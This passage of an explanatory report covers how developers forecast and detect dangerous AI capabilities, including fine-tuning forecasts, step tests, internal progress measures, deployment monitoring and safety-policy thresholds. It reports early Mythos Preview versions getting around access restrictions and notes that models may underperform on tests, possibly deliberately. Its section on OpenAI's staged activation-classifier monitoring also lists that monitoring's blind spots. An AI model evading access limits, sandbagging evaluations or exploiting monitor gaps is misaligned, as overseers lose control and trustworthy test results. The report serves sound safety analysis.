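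Written tests of people using similar models gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on biology tasks done at a computer. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

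This may explain part of the gap in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues note that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The written tests measured what a model knew, but beginners need other kinds of help too.

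The trial could also underestimate the risk. In METR's article, a co-author of the trial points out that the results depended on both the models and the participants' skill at using them, and that people may learn to use models better or build tools around them. The trial also tested models available in mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed.

### Were these arrivals foreseeable?

Some researchers think the security results, at least, should not have been a great surprise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises their argument, which cites earlier evaluations in which models had found flaws and built working exploits. The AI Security Institute's records support this argument. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded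 on 73% of attempts. Opus 4.6 could already complete half of the simulated network attack on average.

This is a good argument for tracking each field separately, but not for relying on the general average. The trend was visible because the Institute had chosen a dangerous ability in advance and kept building harder tests for it. The trend also showed the direction of progress more clearly than its timing. The Epoch AI summary dates from July, after Mythos Preview had made the conclusion much easier to reach.

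There were signs in mathematics too. In August, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered a proof of a weaker version. Under the full hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie exactly on a line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that AI had already proved that these zeros lie within 3/8 of the line, while mathematicians had long known only that they lie within 1/2.

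Even so, someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

Those forecasters did not necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders put a 71% chance on the best score being between 50% and 80% by the end of 2026. GPT-5 Pro's score was 13%. It was harder to work out what a score in that range would mean for a famous unsolved problem.

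The forecasting errors also went in opposite directions. Forecasters expected the Riemann proof about nine years later than it came, but they expected five times as many beginners with language models to complete the core laboratory tasks as actually did. Someone who had learned from the biology trial to discount high test scores would have been even less prepared for the proof.

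## What warning signs are available before a capability matters?

A warning is useful only if it leaves someone time to act, for example by building safeguards, delaying a release or pausing training. Developers can look for warnings in the training data, in smaller models, inside a network while it trains, in tests of the finished model and in reports from users. The earliest signs usually require the most guesswork about what a future model will be able to do.

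### Fine-tuning smaller models

Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used it to forecast when larger models would gain an ability that existing models did not show. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They measured how this effect shrinks with fewer examples, and used that to estimate how strong a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

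They used pretraining loss, L, to measure a model's strength. For a given amount of fine-tuning data, accuracy follows a line that is flat at first and then rises:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the accuracy of a model that has not yet gained the ability, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how quickly accuracy then rises. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

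E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants, and this α has nothing to do with the exponent for skill frequencies. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and recognising grammatical sentences (CoLA). They fitted the formula using only saved versions of an open model with 3 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, these versions did little or no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true turning point for their task, the margin the researchers had set for success.

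To see how early the method could have given a warning, they repeated the forecasts without the strongest of the small models. For MMLU and the word problems, the forecasts still worked with models that had used about a quarter of the training compute of the first successful model (4.3 and 3.9 times less, respectively). The lead was shorter for grammar (2.3 times) and common sense (1.9 times). A developer whose training compute grows fourfold every year would get between about six months and a year of notice.

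A margin of 0.1 nats is fairly lenient. In a separate forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Snell and colleagues estimated that LLaMA 2 models would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so nobody could check the forecast. That model solved 0.16% of the problems, and its loss was 0.15 nats above the predicted turning point. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of model size over this range, an error of 0.1 nats would change the estimated size by a factor of nearly three. The researchers also compared several versions of their formula on the same four tests, so it may be less accurate on a new test.

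The forecast applies only to models trained in much the same way. A second series of open models, which differed from the first only in its training text, began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss. The researchers predicted this correctly, but only after they had also fine-tuned a small model from the second series. Reinforcement learning could also make an ability appear earlier, so a forecast for the pretrained model would come too late.

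A bigger obstacle for rare critical capabilities is that fine-tuning needs examples. The most informative fine-tuning sets often contained a few hundred. Hundreds of worked examples of school mathematics are easy to find, but collecting that many for building a weapon would be dangerous, and no worked examples exist for unproved theorems. Snell and colleagues also expect that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents that must combine many skills.

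Fine-tuning may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. The difference matters most for models with downloadable weights. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous ability, any user with those examples could do the same, so a successful fine-tuning test would be evidence about the existing model as well as the next one.

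### Expert text and single steps

A developer can measure a model's loss on expert writing about a particular ability, using text that was not in its training data. Suppose the ability helps predict one token in a million of ordinary text but one in a hundred of the expert text, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats each. The mean loss on the expert text then falls by 0.03 nats, 10,000 times as much as on ordinary text. The measurement takes little compute, so the developer can repeat it throughout pretraining.

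Qiao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to long-document tokens, which suggests that the loss on such slices can be forecast. But a model can get better at predicting a field's terminology and style without being able to do the work. Expert writing also leaves out much of what practitioners know, which may be one reason high scores on written biology questions predicted beginners' success in the laboratory so poorly.

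A tester can track the probability that a model gives to the correct answer to a hard question, instead of its loss on a whole text. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers improved before the scores did on six tasks. However, Snell and colleagues found that on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even this probability stayed flat before it began to rise. On tests like these, tracking this probability would not have given an earlier warning.

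For a task with many steps, a tester can give the model the correct results of all earlier steps and ask it to do only the next one. The most important results to track are those for the weakest steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on eight of them but only 20% of the time on the other two. Its average success rate per step is 83%, but if errors are independent, it completes the whole task less than 4% of the time. Once its success rate on each of the two weak steps reaches 90%, it completes the task about 75% of the time.

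Partial progress gave some warning in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Before any model completed the whole attack, Claude Opus 4.6 was already completing half of the steps on average. That average showed that the full simulation was no longer far beyond what models could do, but not how soon one would finish it.

Step tests assume that the tester knows how to do the task. A model that is bad at one step may succeed by finding a route that avoids it. But a model that does well when someone supplies the earlier results may still lose track of its own results, or fail to detect its mistakes, over a long attempt.

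### Counting examples in the training text

Developers could in principle get a warning before training starts by counting how often a skill would help predict the training text. Under the quantization model, the rarer a skill is, the more data a network needs to learn it. If similar skills took 1,000 useful examples to learn, and a search suggests that one passage in ten million uses the new skill, the network would need about ten billion passages.

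An error in the count produces a larger error in this forecast. If the search missed nine-tenths of the useful passages, the model would need only a tenth as much data. Developers usually increase model size along with data, and training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a tenfold error in the count would become about a hundredfold error in compute. The fine-tuning method gave warning at most 4.3 times ahead in compute.

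Skills are also harder to search for than facts. For example, there are no obvious keywords for finding text that teaches a network to notice when two parts of a program make conflicting assumptions. Useful examples could come from code reviews, legal contracts or detective stories, and a network that has already learned related skills may need far fewer of them.

Models can combine skills that never appeared together in training, so finding no examples of a combination in the training data is little reassurance. The individual skills are easier to count, but if they are all common, the counts don't show when a model will be able to use them together.

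Post-training again changes how often a skill appears in training. A developer can count the reinforcement-learning tasks that involve a skill, but tasks may also teach skills that their labels don't cover. If Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview learned to exploit software flaws is right, counting tasks labelled as exploitation would have given little warning.

Counting the training material on a topic is a poor way to predict when a capability will appear, but it can help a developer decide what to test. If a new training mix contains ten times as much material on virology as the last one, the developer has good reason to repeat the virology tests, even if the model's general scores have barely changed.

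### Progress inside the network

A network can make progress while its loss stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues studied networks learning parity, the task that Michaud and colleagues later used to test the quantization model. The loss hardly changed for a long time and then dropped. Before the drop, the connections to the relevant digits grew slowly, and the researchers could track this growth by measuring how far the network's parameters had moved.

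Neel Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It quickly memorised its training examples but learned to answer new ones only much later. The researchers worked out that the finished network treated numbers as angles around a circle. They then looked for this method in earlier saved versions and found it had been developing for thousands of training steps before accuracy on new examples improved.

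An alarm based on such a measure could go off well before a test score changed. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they knew what to look for during training, and when a large model is developing a new ability, there is no finished network to study.

POLCA searches for hidden breakthroughs without needing a description of the skill, but it has been tried on language models of only 40 million parameters. Bohacek and colleagues used concept dictionaries that work on models with billions of parameters, and a developer could in principle use them to watch for new concepts as a model trains. The study's results also show a risk of false alarms, because a model can represent a concept without being able to do anything useful with it.

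Some developers already monitor the internal activity of much larger models, but to catch bad behaviour rather than new abilities. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it runs activation classifiers, small detectors that read this activity, on every token the monitored models produce. Because such a detector needs examples of the activity it is meant to find, it can recognise a familiar kind of attack in progress but is less suited to forecasting an ability that no model has yet had.

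### Monitoring real use

Users try things that no tester thought of, so monitoring a model after release can uncover abilities that tests missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ways the company might learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators and the press. For some forms of manipulation, such as influence campaigns, it also treats monitoring after release as a better safeguard than advance testing.

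A developer's own staff are often the earliest users. Anthropic's employees saw early versions of Mythos Preview get around access restrictions that its tests had not covered. OpenAI greatly expanded its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before then, it had not monitored all training runs and other model use involving tools.

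In the new system, the activation classifiers pass suspicious activity to slower and more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

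Monitoring in stages makes sense because rare events are easily lost among false alarms. If a detector raises 100 false alarms for every real case, a second check that keeps every real case and removes 99% of the false alarms leaves one false alarm per real case.

Monitoring usually detects an ability late, and the first sign may be the harm it causes. But monitoring a service with millions of users can reveal an ability that is still too unreliable to show up in a small test, and developers can use real requests to update extreme-value forecasts.

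Monitoring still misses some cases. An automated detector mostly finds what it was designed to find, and a user may have no reason to report a success. Developers cannot watch people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and an investigator who finds a break-in may not be able to tell whether a model helped, or which one.

### Margins and retesting in safety policies

Developers test models only periodically, so they need to leave enough margin for progress between tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this with early-warning evaluations and alert thresholds. An alert threshold is meant to signal that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. At that level, the model could pose severe risks without safeguards. Google may test more often or change the threshold if progress outpaces the existing margin.

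Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has important new abilities or is materially stronger, partly by looking at general benchmarks. A narrow new ability might barely change those benchmark scores, so Google might not run the full assessment that would have found it. Google may also run lighter versions of its early-warning tests at this stage, which would reduce the risk, but its framework does not commit Google to running them every time.

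According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once required a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. At the same time, it scheduled full assessments for every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, or every six months of post-training improvements. The post-training interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left too little time to improve the tests.

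These margins are large compared with how far ahead forecasts can reach. At best, the fine-tuning method made predictions 4.3 times ahead in training compute, which would not have covered a sixfold buffer. Effective compute also grows faster than raw compute because it also counts algorithmic efficiency. A model with three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

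The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy instead requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic itself judges what counts as significant. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

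Under its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to bring out its abilities. When the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes acted as if the model had. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

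Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it meets several conditions. The company must be able to describe a plausible way the ability could lead to severe harm, and to measure abilities closely related to that harm. These conditions are sensible for designing a test, but they exclude dangers that nobody has imagined or knows how to measure. The framework puts less well-understood abilities in a separate research category.

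### Thresholds that depend on the pace of progress

Both companies use the speed of progress as one warning sign for automated AI research. In OpenAI's framework, a superhuman research agent is a leading indicator of the Critical level. The lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer could confirm the lagging indicator only after its models had already improved a great deal.

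Anthropic's threshold can apply when the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities doubles, or is about to, and automation is plausibly a major cause. The company clarified in July that it would not count a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it also means that average progress could stay steady, without meeting the threshold, while AI took over much of the research.

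In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate doesn't settle the dispute, because faster research does not necessarily speed up progress by the same factor.

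### Did the tests give enough warning?

OpenAI's tests of Astra gave a warning before the model's release. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many of the model's workloads paused until they met stricter security standards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evidence had confirmed the result. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

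The early alarm therefore came 25 days before OpenAI announced its firmer conclusion, but after training had produced a model with the ability. OpenAI could still change how it released Astra, but it was too late to decide whether to create such a model. The late warning is more of a problem because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against Critical abilities during development. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

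Biology tests are a less certain case. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked on difficult scenarios with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biology. But he expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, causing a step change. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

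An existing model's abilities can grow after its last scheduled test if users find better instructions or connect it to better tools. A small improvement in judgement could also remove the main obstacle in several scenarios at once, so steady gains on earlier tests would be a poor guide to the next result.

Mowshowitz also wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold. Unless a developer sets a number in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether it is changing the threshold as its models improve. Anthropic says it gave up predefined tests because they may miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and because the best tests change often. A developer could reduce the disagreement by publishing provisional trigger scores and explaining any later change.

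A model may also underperform on some tests, deliberately or not, so a low score does not prove that it lacks an ability.

The table compares the main signals. "Outside evaluators" means organisations to which a developer gives special access.

| Signal | What it needs | How early it comes | How it fails | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of examples in training data | The training data and a way to recognise the skill | Before training | Misses disguised examples, new combinations and the effects of post-training | Developers; anyone if the data is public |
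| Fine-tuning smaller models | Saved models and often hundreds of worked examples | 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on four tests | No safe or available examples; a change in training methods | Developers; anyone for open models |
| Loss on expert text | Unseen text that reflects the ability | During pretraining | Measures familiarity with a field rather than the ability to act | Developers; outside evaluators if they can see token probabilities |
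| Tests of single steps | A known route to the goal and a grader for each step | While the whole task still fails | The model takes another route, or cannot link the steps | Developers and outside evaluators; the public if they publish results |
| Internal progress measures | Saved versions of the network and usually knowledge of the mechanism | Before scores move, in small networks | Nobody knows what to look for, or a concept appears without a usable ability | Developers; researchers for open models |
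| Tests with alert thresholds | A specific threat, good tests and a safety margin | Weeks before release in Astra's case | A jump between tests, or better techniques found by users | Developers and outside evaluators; the public through reports |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Access to activity and people to investigate it | During internal use or after release | Harm comes first, or nobody notices or reports the success | Developers see most; the public sees what they or others disclose |
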